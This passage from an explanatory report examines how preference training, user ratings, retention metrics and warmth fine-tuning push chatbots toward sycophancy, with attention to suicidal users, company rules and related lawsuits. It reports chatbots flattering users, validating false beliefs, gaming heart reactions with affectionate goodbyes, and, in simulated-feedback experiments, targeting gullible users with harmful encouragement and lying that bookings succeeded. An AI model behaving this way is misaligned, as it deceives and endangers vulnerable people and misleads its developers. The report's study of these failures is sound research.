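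This is consistent with Theorem 1, which takes the reward as given, whatever its source. It shows that a reward can favour agreement even when the visible content of the data does not. In the pairs that compare a large model's replies with a small one's, the scores that best fit the data are high for whatever the large model is more likely than the small one to write, including replies that give in to objections.

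To test this explanation, Blank and colleagues trained 15 versions of OLMo 3 on replies from different pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' rates of giving in explained 76% of the variation in the trained versions' rates. Six other training methods that contrast preferred and rejected replies raised sycophancy at least as much as DPO. Fine-tuning on the preferred replies alone produced less than half the increase.

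In a further check using Tülu 3, the original preference data, in which GPT models judged replies from a varied pool, slightly reduced how often the model gave in. When the researchers kept the same prompts but had the large and small models write the replies, the rate more than doubled. The comparison is close to a controlled experiment on the choice of data, though it covers only factual multiple-choice questions and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

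### From factual questions to sensitive conversations

The mathematics treats each prompt separately, as if training could change the replies to one message without affecting any others. In a real network, all replies depend on the same parameters, so training on code or trivia can change how the chatbot talks to someone in distress. Developers can use the theorem to work out the effect of a known reward on a known prompt, but not to predict what reward the chatbot will act on in conversations that the ratings barely covered.

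Results from real models fit the view that preference training can make models more or less sycophantic. In the largest study so far, *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) tested 741 checkpoints from 30 open model lineages. They gave each checkpoint a short first-person account of something the user had done, inserted a verdict that the action was wrong or acceptable, and then had the user disagree. They also used a neutral follow-up message to measure how often the model changed the verdict when the user didn't disagree.

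In most lineages, models already gave in to the user after pretraining alone. Later training raised the average rate in some lineages and lowered it in others, and the median size of the change was 11 percentage points. It had a clearer effect on *which* accounts a model gave in on. For Tülu 3, predicting this pattern from the model's behaviour without pressure left some error. Adding data from the model's own checkpoint after preference training removed 85% of that error, while adding data from a related model, trained from the same base model by another route, removed only 19%. On one of OLMo 3's two training routes, however, instruction tuning had already determined most of the pattern before preference training.

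A chatbot's average sycophancy score can therefore stay the same even if it gives in during different conversations than before. This is expected if reward gaps differ between prompts, though Huang and Cai did not measure them. A company that tests its chatbot on everyday advice would learn little from an unchanged average about how the chatbot responds to people at risk of suicide.

The theorem applies to any measurable behaviour, including fulfilling requests. Let g be 1 if the chatbot simply writes the student's message to the friends, and suppose instruction tuning has left it doing so 90% of the time. In the earlier example where most raters missed the risk, they favoured that reply by 0.13. At β = 5, this preference raises the rate only to about 95%, because the rate was already high. Almost all of the behaviour would come from instruction tuning, and the ratings would merely fail to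 correct it.

The same mechanism would help the student if raters favoured a reply that first asks how the student is coping. If 62% of them did, the rate of simply writing the message would fall from 90% to 85% at β = 1, and to 44% at β = 5. These figures are invented, and Shapira's experiments all used factual questions.

Favourable ratings can only reinforce replies that the model produces. If the starting model asks how the student is coping in only one of every 10,000 replies, about 0.3% of batches of 32 candidates will contain such a reply. The reward model will almost never have one to score, however high the score would be.

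## Training on user approval, return visits and warmth

Companies pay people to compare replies. They also get free feedback from users, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and whether users come back the next day. This feedback is worth using because it comes from the people the chatbot is supposed to serve, but someone in distress may approve of a reply that harms them. The best-documented case of user approval making a major chatbot worse is an update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

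### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI usually updated it by testing many small training changes separately, then combining them into one model. The April changes included better use of user feedback, improved memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user from earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone.

One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Such a signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them towards impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

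Adding a new signal can weaken the effect of an old one, even if the old one is unchanged, because training responds to the weighted sum of the two. Suppose the primary signal scores validating replies 0.5 lower than other replies, user ratings score them 0.8 higher, and a chatbot starts out validating in 30% of its replies. With the primary signal alone, that share falls to about 3% at β = 5. If each signal gets half the weight, the combined score for validating replies is 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.15 higher than for other replies, and the share rises to about 48%. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its real weights.

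OpenAI had also seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Later work makes a broader effect more plausible. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to draw out unwarranted agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the supposed user directly before the message increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, so the extra text alone was not the cause. The profiles were synthetic, and real memories are often patchier.

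OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the model's sycophancy. The model did well on automated tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch tracked sycophancy. The safety tests covered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide, but they focused mostly on direct harms by malicious users. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though several were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

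OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and began a rollback the following Monday that took about 24 hours. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A few days later it added that it would block future launches over such problems even when A/B tests looked good.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company did not report testing it by retraining the model without the new signal. Employees gave a simpler explanation to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), whose New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former staff. In that version, the teams that examined the update concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. User approval is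 a cause in both accounts, but the official one allows for a larger role for the other changes.

### Why users' own ratings may be more biased

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings lean most towards agreement when people rate replies to their own messages, which they call author-coupled labelling. This conjecture applies directly to thumbs-up data.

Suppose people who hold a mistaken belief prefer a reply that agrees with it over one that corrects it 80% of the time, and people who don't hold the belief prefer the agreeing reply 35% of the time. If one in five independent raters holds the belief, the agreeing reply wins 44% of comparisons. Its reward is then 0.24 lower than the correcting reply's, so training favours correction. If the raters are instead the users who hold the belief, the agreeing reply wins 80% of comparisons and its reward is 1.39 higher. The difference could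 be larger in a conversation about despair, because few independent raters would agree with a stranger who believes they are a burden to their family.

Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture. In a direct test, independent raters and the people who wrote the messages would judge the same replies. Bhattacharjee's team provides some indirect evidence. It measured how often people preferred the more agreeable of two replies in three datasets with different kinds of rater. Each gap in the table is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable.

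| | Chatbot Arena | hh-rlhf | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose | Users of a public comparison site | Crowdworkers in the role of users | Annotators from five countries |
| Preferred reply more agreeable | 28.4% | 35.5% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 51.8% | 39.6% | 69.8% |
| Preferred reply less agreeable | 19.8% | 24.9% | 14.3% |
| Gap, low-stakes claims | +7.8 | +12.5 | +1.0 |
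| Gap, high-stakes claims | +16.3 | +2.9 | +1.8 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and much of it is for agreement with valid claims, where agreeing is right. But Chatbot Arena users, who brought their own questions, favoured agreement more when the stakes were high, while the crowdworkers favoured it less. The Arena users also showed by far the strongest preference for agreement when someone's moral or interpersonal claim was wrong. These results fit the conjecture but support it only weakly, because the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions, and the crowdworkers judged conversations they had held themselves.

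*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in users' ratings of Claude, a commercial chatbot. The study ran an automated classifier on more than 500,000 rated conversations to find those that could lead users to form a distorted view of reality, let Claude make a moral judgement for them, or hand over a personal decision or action, for example by having Claude write an entire message to a partner. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

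Users gave lower ratings when they could see that something had gone wrong. Conversations with signs that a user had come to believe something false still scored above average, but conversations with signs that a user had acted on Claude's words against their own values scored well below average. Many users in the second group expressed regret, often about sending a message Claude had drafted.

These findings are observational. Most users never rate anything, the ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply. Sharma, McCain and colleagues also tested a standard preference model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies. On 360 synthetic prompts, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies did not much change the rate of disempowering replies. The model did not show the strong preference for such replies that users'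 ratings suggested, but it did little to protect users from them.

### Finding the users who reward harm

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model can learn harmful behavior from user feedback even when only a few users reward it. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training, on feedback from users simulated by other language models. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from single replies labelled good or bad, the same form as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

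The researchers built four settings. In the therapy setting, users wanted to do something harmful, such as misuse drugs or steal, and approved when the chatbot supported them. In the other three, users wanted help with a booking that had failed, asked whether to try something risky, or asked about politics. The model behaved well at first in almost every case, but within a few rounds of training it encouraged harmful plans, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded and endorsed extreme political views. Larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family showed the same pattern.

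In a second version of the therapy setting, some users rewarded harmful encouragement and the rest rewarded good advice. Short background descriptions portrayed the first group as gullible or overdependent and the second as independent. Even when the first group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to pick them out and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The model could also do this from other cues, without being told that a user was gullible.

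The majority offers so little protection because reward gaps differ between prompts, and a prompt includes any information the chatbot has about the user. Suppose harmful encouragement scores 1 point higher with 2% of users and 1 point lower with the other 98%. The average gap is −0.96, so a model learns to avoid harmful encouragement unless it can distinguish the two groups, in which case it earns the most reward by encouraging only the 2%. Williams and colleagues point out that a chatbot usually has no information about the paid annotators who will judge its replies, so it has less opportunity to exploit any one of them.

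The remedies they tried worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Having GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the model stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of making them. General tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed little difference between the harmful models and the original, and none when only 2% of users rewarded harm.

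When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, which it had not done in training, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. The researchers compare this to a person finding reasons for what they already want to do, and caution that the written reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its reply.

The experiment shows how training on feedback that rewards harm can change a model, but not how many real users give such feedback, because the researchers simulated it. They considered a trial on real people too costly and ethically doubtful. The Claude ratings suggest that some users reward replies that may harm them. Neither study measured what happens when a chatbot learns from the ratings of people with suicidal thoughts.

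### A live trial with heart reactions

Meta has trained a chatbot on the reactions of real users, though its researchers did not look for manipulation. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart that people can attach to a reply from Meta AI as the training signal. Only about one reply in a thousand receives a heart. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would receive one, and combined its score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

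They then gave three versions of the chatbot to randomly chosen users, with at least a million prompts per version.

| Version | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – |
| Moderate | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +9.7% |
| Aggressive | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +28% |

Hearts are so rare that a 28% increase means roughly three more for every 10,000 replies. The chatbot's tone changed more noticeably, becoming more positive and bubbly. In some training runs it learned to end conversations with repeated affectionate goodbyes, which attracted hearts without helping anyone. Its helpfulness and safety scores fell, and helpfulness fell further in the aggressive version.

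The heart model also tended to give justified refusals low scores, because people seldom react warmly to a refusal. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of the training data, with little success, and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them. So in the rare conversations where a chatbot should withhold what a user asks for, training on the heart model's scores encourages it to comply as well as to be cheerful. The researchers did not measure sycophancy and reported nothing about conversations in a crisis.

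They chose hearts partly because hearts predict user retention, which is a commercial goal. When the share of a new user's first-day replies with hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. For thumbs-up ratings, the odds were 5% higher. These are correlations, and satisfied people may simply give more positive ratings and return more often. But a company that trains on hearts for this reason is indirectly training for retention.

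### Choosing a version because people return

Return visits also played a part in OpenAI's April update, later in the process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company began tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023, and that some staff found this controversial. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told the reporters that colleagues had asked why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

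For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o and narrowed them down to the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety tests. They then tested these on users, and a version known internally as HH won. According to four employees, users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily.

HH still had to pass what the company called a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of that team said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team opened an internal channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI released HH anyway. OpenAI gave a milder account, in which testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing.

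ChatGPT's most vocal users complained immediately about the release, even though people in the A/B test had liked the same version. A test that adds up small individual preferences can miss a fault that becomes obvious when users discuss their experiences with each other. OpenAI then went back to GG, a version from late March. It publicly described GG as more balanced, but chief executive Sam Altman had written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to the investigation, OpenAI kept GG because reverting to an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

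A somewhat sycophantic model therefore remained the default until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. By the time they published, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, including one from the parents of the teenager Adam Raine. Serious harm occurred alongside this behaviour, but these cases can't establish how often the behaviour caused it, since people already in crisis also turn to chatbots.

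GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back more against delusions. Some users complained that it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. In October, Altman announced that ChatGPT could become friendlier again, and users gained a choice of personalities. That month Turley told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users and that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

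Training on return visits can reshape every kind of reply over thousands of small steps. A company that instead chooses a finished model by its return rate can only pick from the versions it has already made, much as best-of-N selection picks from replies the chatbot has already written. One choice among a handful of versions exerts little optimisation pressure, but the effect can add up if each chosen version becomes the starting point for the next. The company had also already trained the April candidates on users' ratings. Neither OpenAI's account nor the investigation reports that the company used return visits as a reward in training.

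Training directly on return visits would also be hard. Han's team warns that retention is difficult to predict from individual replies because it is a long-term outcome with many causes. A company is more likely to train on a quick signal that correlates with retention, as Meta did, and to use return visits to judge the result.

### The dispute over commercial motive

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that many of the commenters it studied saw sycophancy as a business decision to maximise engagement and retention. Commenters blamed RLHF in only about 0.05% of the discussion. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that chatbots providing emotional support affirm a person's interpretation and then invite another message, which does more to keep the conversation going than to support the person's long-term well-being.

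OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company builds ChatGPT to help users thrive and reach their goals, and that it pays attention to whether they return because that shows the product is useful.

The disagreement depends largely on what a return visit means. A student may come back daily because the chatbot explains statistics well, or because they have stopped seeing their friends and have nobody else to talk to. A company that measures success by daily users counts both as successes. OpenAI had some reason to doubt that more use is always better. In a month-long study of 981 people that it ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use harmed them, since lonely or troubled people may use a chatbot more.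 Either way, the people who use a chatbot most are not reliably the ones it helps most.

There is good evidence that commercial metrics influenced OpenAI's decision to release HH, because they outweighed a warning from the team responsible for judging the model's tone. There is much less evidence that OpenAI set out to make a sycophantic product. Its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, it withdrew HH within days, and it later released a less validating model that some customers disliked. Research models such as OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, which have no subscribers, are also sycophantic. Commercial pressure can unintentionally strengthen the tendency when a company keeps the versions that users like.

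### Training a model to be warm

Even a company that ignored ratings and return visits might want its chatbot to sound kind. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* that training a model to sound warm can make it less truthful, even without user feedback.

For the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 ChatGPT replies, taken from 1,617 real conversations, in a warmer style. Their instructions, which the preprint prints, were to write in the voice of the user's closest and most supportive friend, with empathy, reassurance and validation of feelings, and to leave every fact unchanged. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o. Human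 raters confirmed that the results sounded warmer.

The original and warm models answered questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models got between 4% and 35% wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by an average of 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The article's abstract gives larger increases of 10 to 30 points.

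In some questions, the researchers also included a sentence about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the chatbot or the stakes, and in others they included a mistaken belief. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

| What the message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
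| Admiration for or deference to the chatbot | 5.2 |
| A mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The estimates come from several statistical models, so small differences between the rows mean little. Sadness had a clear effect, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. In the article's example, a user who feels down about everything says they think the earth is flat. The original model gently corrects them, while the warm model says how sorry it is and agrees that the earth is flat.

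Fine-tuning can damage a model in many ways, so the team checked whether warmth itself caused the errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest Llama on one test. They wrote shorter replies, but accounting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. In the most informative check, the team trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Instructing a model to be warm, with no training, also raised errors, but the increase was smaller and less consistent.

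These checks are strong evidence that the warm style caused the errors. The training replies were supposed to keep their facts, so the models probably did not learn false answers from them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth often goes together with avoiding disagreement in the human writing and ratings that models learn from, and that training for one may bring out the other. The instructions may have contributed because they called for replies that validate feelings, and the models could have started validating beliefs as well. The warm and cold replies may also have differed in ways other than warmth.

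Bhattacharjee's team found a smaller effect when an AI judge rewarded values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They asked Claude Opus to write the judge's scoring guides without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for supportiveness rewarded replies that validate the user's views. For each of 20 values, the team trained some copies of a small Llama model with a guide that favoured the value and others with a guide that favoured its opposite. Training towards the value produced more inappropriate agreement than training towards its opposite in all 20 cases, by 3 percentage points on average and 6 for supportiveness. The team had picked values that were likely to have this effect, and 20 randomly chosen values gave mixed results.

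The *Science* experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggested that warmth need not involve agreement. A developer who wants a kind chatbot therefore has to train it on examples of kind disagreement, because general examples of friendliness may teach it to give in to users. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using skilled therapists' replies but have not tested this.

None of the warmth tests concerned suicide, and most used questions with factual answers. The warm models refused openly harmful requests about as often as the originals, so a warmer chatbot would probably still refuse a direct request for dangerous instructions. The results are more worrying for a message like the student's, which combines sadness with a mistaken belief about expulsion and contains nothing an ordinary safety filter would stop.

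## What developers tell models to do when suicide comes up

Training on ratings and return visits pushes a model towards replies that people like. Written rules let a developer ask for something else, such as withholding an answer the user wants. A rule changes a model only when someone uses it in training. Staff can write example replies that follow the rule, raters can apply it when comparing replies, and another language model can apply it when scoring them.

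In the first draft of its Model Spec, *Large Language Model Spec* (2024), OpenAI said it planned for researchers and data labellers to use the document as guidelines when creating data for RLHF. It had not yet used the draft this way, though it had based parts of it on documents it had already used for RLHF. It was also working on ways for models to learn from the text directly.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes how the company now trains models to follow the Spec and tests whether they do. The Spec includes short sample exchanges for difficult requests near the line between good and bad replies, usually showing one of each. OpenAI also released a separate, small set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible.

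An invented example shows how rewording a scoring guide can change what training rewards. Suppose a user discloses suicidal thoughts and asks for dangerous information. At first, a reply earns one point for withholding the information. The developer then adds a point for staying in the conversation. In the last column, withholding earns three points instead of one.

| Reply | Withholding only | Staying added | Withholding tripled |
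|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses and ends the conversation | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Withholds the information and keeps talking | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Gives the information and keeps talking | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under the first guide, an abrupt refusal scores as well as a supportive one. Adding a point for staying in the conversation puts the supportive refusal ahead, but the harmful reply now scores as well as the abrupt refusal. This matters little if the chatbot often produces the supportive refusal, because training will favour that reply. If it mostly produces the other two, training no longer favours the abrupt refusal over the harmful reply unless withholding is given more weight. The wording of a rule to keep talking is therefore not enough to show whether it weakens a safeguard, because that also depends on the weights and on the replies the model already gives.

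OpenAI deals with conflicts between its rules by giving each one a level of authority. Users and developers can override the defaults, which are OpenAI's best guess at what people want when they haven't stated a preference, but not the hard rules. The levels determine which rule a model should follow, but OpenAI does not publish how much each rule counts in training.

OpenAI gives several reasons why its models still depart from the Spec. The document usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead, so training may lag behind it. Training can also accidentally teach something that contradicts the Spec, and it can't cover every situation users create. A model can learn to give the right replies in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently in new situations. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is an example of accidental teaching, since it made the model more sycophantic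 although OpenAI's rules already discouraged sycophancy.

### OpenAI's rules from 2022 to 2026

OpenAI's earliest published guidelines for ChatGPT date from July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. ChatGPT was supposed to decline requests for inappropriate content, such as material that promotes hatred or glorifies violence (Fortune, 2023). A catalogue entry for the guidelines, *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*, describes them as part of the fine-tuning process. According to the wrongful-death lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents, the same guidelines listed self-harm as inappropriate content and gave a stock refusal as the right reply.

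OpenAI describes its early approach differently, writing in *Helping people when they need it most* that since early 2023 it has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and to shift into supportive, empathic language. The two accounts are compatible, because a model can refuse a request and still comfort the person. But if OpenAI's account is right, even its early approach involved more than refusing.

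OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec on 8 May 2024 (*Introducing the Model Spec*, 2024). In the draft, OpenAI told models how to handle conversations about mental health. They should give users a space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support, and provide crisis resources when users indicated suicidal intent. They should not change the subject or end the conversation.

The 12 February 2025 version of OpenAI (2025) had two main rules on suicide, the first a hard rule that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm". In the sample exchange, a user asks about suicide methods. The good reply declines, expresses concern, gives crisis contacts and offers to keep listening. The bad reply begins to supply the information.

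Under the second rule, a default for mental health conversations, the assistant should reply supportively, acknowledge the user's feelings and avoid judgment, diagnoses and unrealistic reassurance. OpenAI also strengthened the earlier wording, so that the assistant should "never change or quit the conversation". It marked three sample replies to a suicidal user as violations. In one, the assistant says it isn't a therapist and gives a helpline. In another, it insists that life has much to offer, and in the third it changes the subject.

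The two rules are compatible as written, because a model can refuse the information and still stay with the person. If they conflict, the ban takes precedence. A neighbouring rule on illegal behaviour is less compatible with them. When a user's intent was unclear, the assistant was normally supposed to assume the best and comply, and never to ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. OpenAI did not write that rule for suicide, but a model trained on it could still apply the same habit to ambiguous questions from people in distress, where clinicians want a chatbot to ask about intent.

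In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) extended the hard rule to users who never mention suicide. The assistant should respond in the same supportive, safety-oriented way when the context strongly suggests a credible risk to the user's life. In the new sample exchange, a user mentions recent losses and then asks a practical question. The bad reply sympathises and then answers the question, which OpenAI notes ignores the implication. Moore and colleagues had already found that GPT-4o made almost the same mistake when they tested chatbots as therapists.

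That version also covered agreement more directly, as OpenAI wanted the assistant to acknowledge a user's feelings without endorsing or building on false beliefs that could cause distress. Another hard rule, on respecting real-world ties, includes a sample exchange similar to the case of the student who failed the exam. A user feels like giving up on people and wonders about no longer talking to any friends. In the good reply, the assistant accepts that a short break can be fine, warns that cutting everyone off might feel lonelier in the long run, and asks whether the user has thought about telling the friends how they feel. In the bad reply, the assistant agrees that people let you down and offers itself instead.

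But the student also asked for a text message to send. OpenAI's example contains no task, so it doesn't show whether the assistant should write the message. Deciding this would be the harder part for a model trained to fulfil requests.

OpenAI's good replies in these exchanges also all omit the first of NIMH's five steps, which is to ask directly about suicide. Even when the risk is only implied, the assistant expresses concern and refers the user elsewhere without checking whether the concern is justified. These samples can influence what trainers write and reward, so a model could follow the Spec closely and still skip a question that clinicians consider essential.

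In December 2025, OpenAI added principles for users under 18. It already had safeguards for them, so that the model takes extra care with subjects such as self-harm and suicide, and with requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

OpenAI's current Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as a reorganisation around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes considering the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant professional norms. A new subsection explains how a model should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend. When a question is about suicide, this context often shows whether it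 is dangerous or harmless.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new spec with the previous version and finds them similar in philosophy and practice, with essentially the same levels of authority. But OpenAI now puts less emphasis on preventing physical harm when it explains what the hard rules are for. Mowshowitz considers this a bad change.

Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's warning that a model fails where it is most needed if it follows instructions only literally or "optimizes for immediate approval". OpenAI says the model should also consider how users might respond if they saw consequences they had overlooked or had a chance to think more carefully. For example, it can mention that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat that prediction as the user's decision.

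This is good guidance for the student. A model that follows it would mention the exam rules and the downside of losing touch with friends, then leave the choice to the student. Training a model on it will be harder. Mowshowitz objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. If that is right, two graders who both know the passage could still score the same reply differently.

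### Anthropic's guidance

Anthropic's main public document on Claude's behaviour is its constitution, which relies more on character and judgment than OpenAI's rules do. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on virtue with OpenAI's rules for action, and thinks OpenAI's October revision widened the difference. OpenAI also removed sections on loving humanity and being curious, which it described as part of deleting style guidance.

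The two companies' positions on suicide are closer than this contrast suggests. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution also combines a fixed minimum with adjustable defaults. When a life is at risk, Claude should point people to emergency services or basic safety information, even if the business that built the product instructs otherwise. Users can ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, but only if there are no signs of risk.

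Graders can check a specific rule such as "never quit the conversation" fairly consistently, but a model may apply the rule where it does harm. A general instruction to care about the person covers situations nobody foresaw, but raters or grading models must decide what it means in each one. Neither kind of instruction had stopped the companies' models from answering some dangerous factual questions in the RAND tests of March 2026.

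### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, and in October they amended their complaint to include the history of the Model Spec. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025), they allege that Adam spent hours a day talking with ChatGPT and that OpenAI weakened its self-harm protocols two months before he died by removing suicide and self-harm from a list of disallowed content in the Spec. They also object to the May 2024 instruction not to quit the conversation, which they say replaced a clear duty to refuse.

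OpenAI disputes the family's account. Its *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) expresses sympathy for the family but argues that the original complaint quoted selected parts of Adam's chats that need more context. It says that OpenAI's court response includes "difficult facts" about his mental health and life circumstances, and that the company submitted the transcripts under seal. According to press reports, OpenAI's response also denied causing the death, attributed it partly to misuse of the product, and stated that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. The family later chose to keep only some of the transcripts under seal. No court has ruled on whose account of the chats is right.

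The text of the February 2025 Spec supports the family's claim only in part. OpenAI told models never to quit conversations about mental health, and it ruled out replies that give only a helpline. But the same document contained a hard rule against enabling self-harm, with a sample refusal, so even if OpenAI took the subject off one list, it still prohibited supplying the information. The family's claim is stronger if it means that OpenAI replaced a simple rule with one that requires more judgment. A model can refuse without understanding much about the person, but the newer rule requires it to stay in the conversation, support the person and withhold the information, all at once, in every reply.

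The public documents don't show whether the revision changed ChatGPT's behaviour. OpenAI describes the Spec as a target for behaviour, not a full account of its training or its internal policies. A revision in February could have affected the model that Adam used in March only if OpenAI had trained on the new wording by then, or had adopted the policy before publishing it. To find out, the court would need the instructions that OpenAI gave its raters, how much weight it gave their judgments, and the results of testing the model on the same conversations before and after the change. The parties could get some of this through discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence.

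Adam died about two weeks before OpenAI released the sycophantic update of late April 2025, so that update was not involved in his death. The versions he used may still have been sycophantic, because Altman's admission of sycophancy also applied to the version from late March.

### The coordinated cases and the state lawsuits

Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California granted a petition to coordinate 12 lawsuits from around the state, including *Raine*, as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (*Order Re*, 3 February 2026). OpenAI supported the petition. Adam's father and First County Bank, the plaintiff in another of the cases, opposed it.

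Judge Murphy recommended San Francisco as the site and paused all 12 cases until a trial judge took over the coordinated proceeding. During the pause, the parties could not file motions over evidence or challenge each other's pleadings, but they still had to discuss outstanding requests for evidence in good faith. The order concerns only how the courts will manage the cases, and the judge made no finding about whether ChatGPT is defective or caused any death.

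The lawyers who asked for coordination argued that the original eight cases involve the same version of the same product. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster harmful dependency through features including a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, constant availability, and "heightened sycophancy to mirror and affirm user emotions". They also allege that the product pushes users to continue a conversation over many turns. These allegations cover much more than the Model Spec's wording, so if a jury accepted them, OpenAI could be liable even if its written rules on suicide were sound.

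On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. They allege that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win users' trust (Newsroom America, *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). They claim it then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and coaching users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others.

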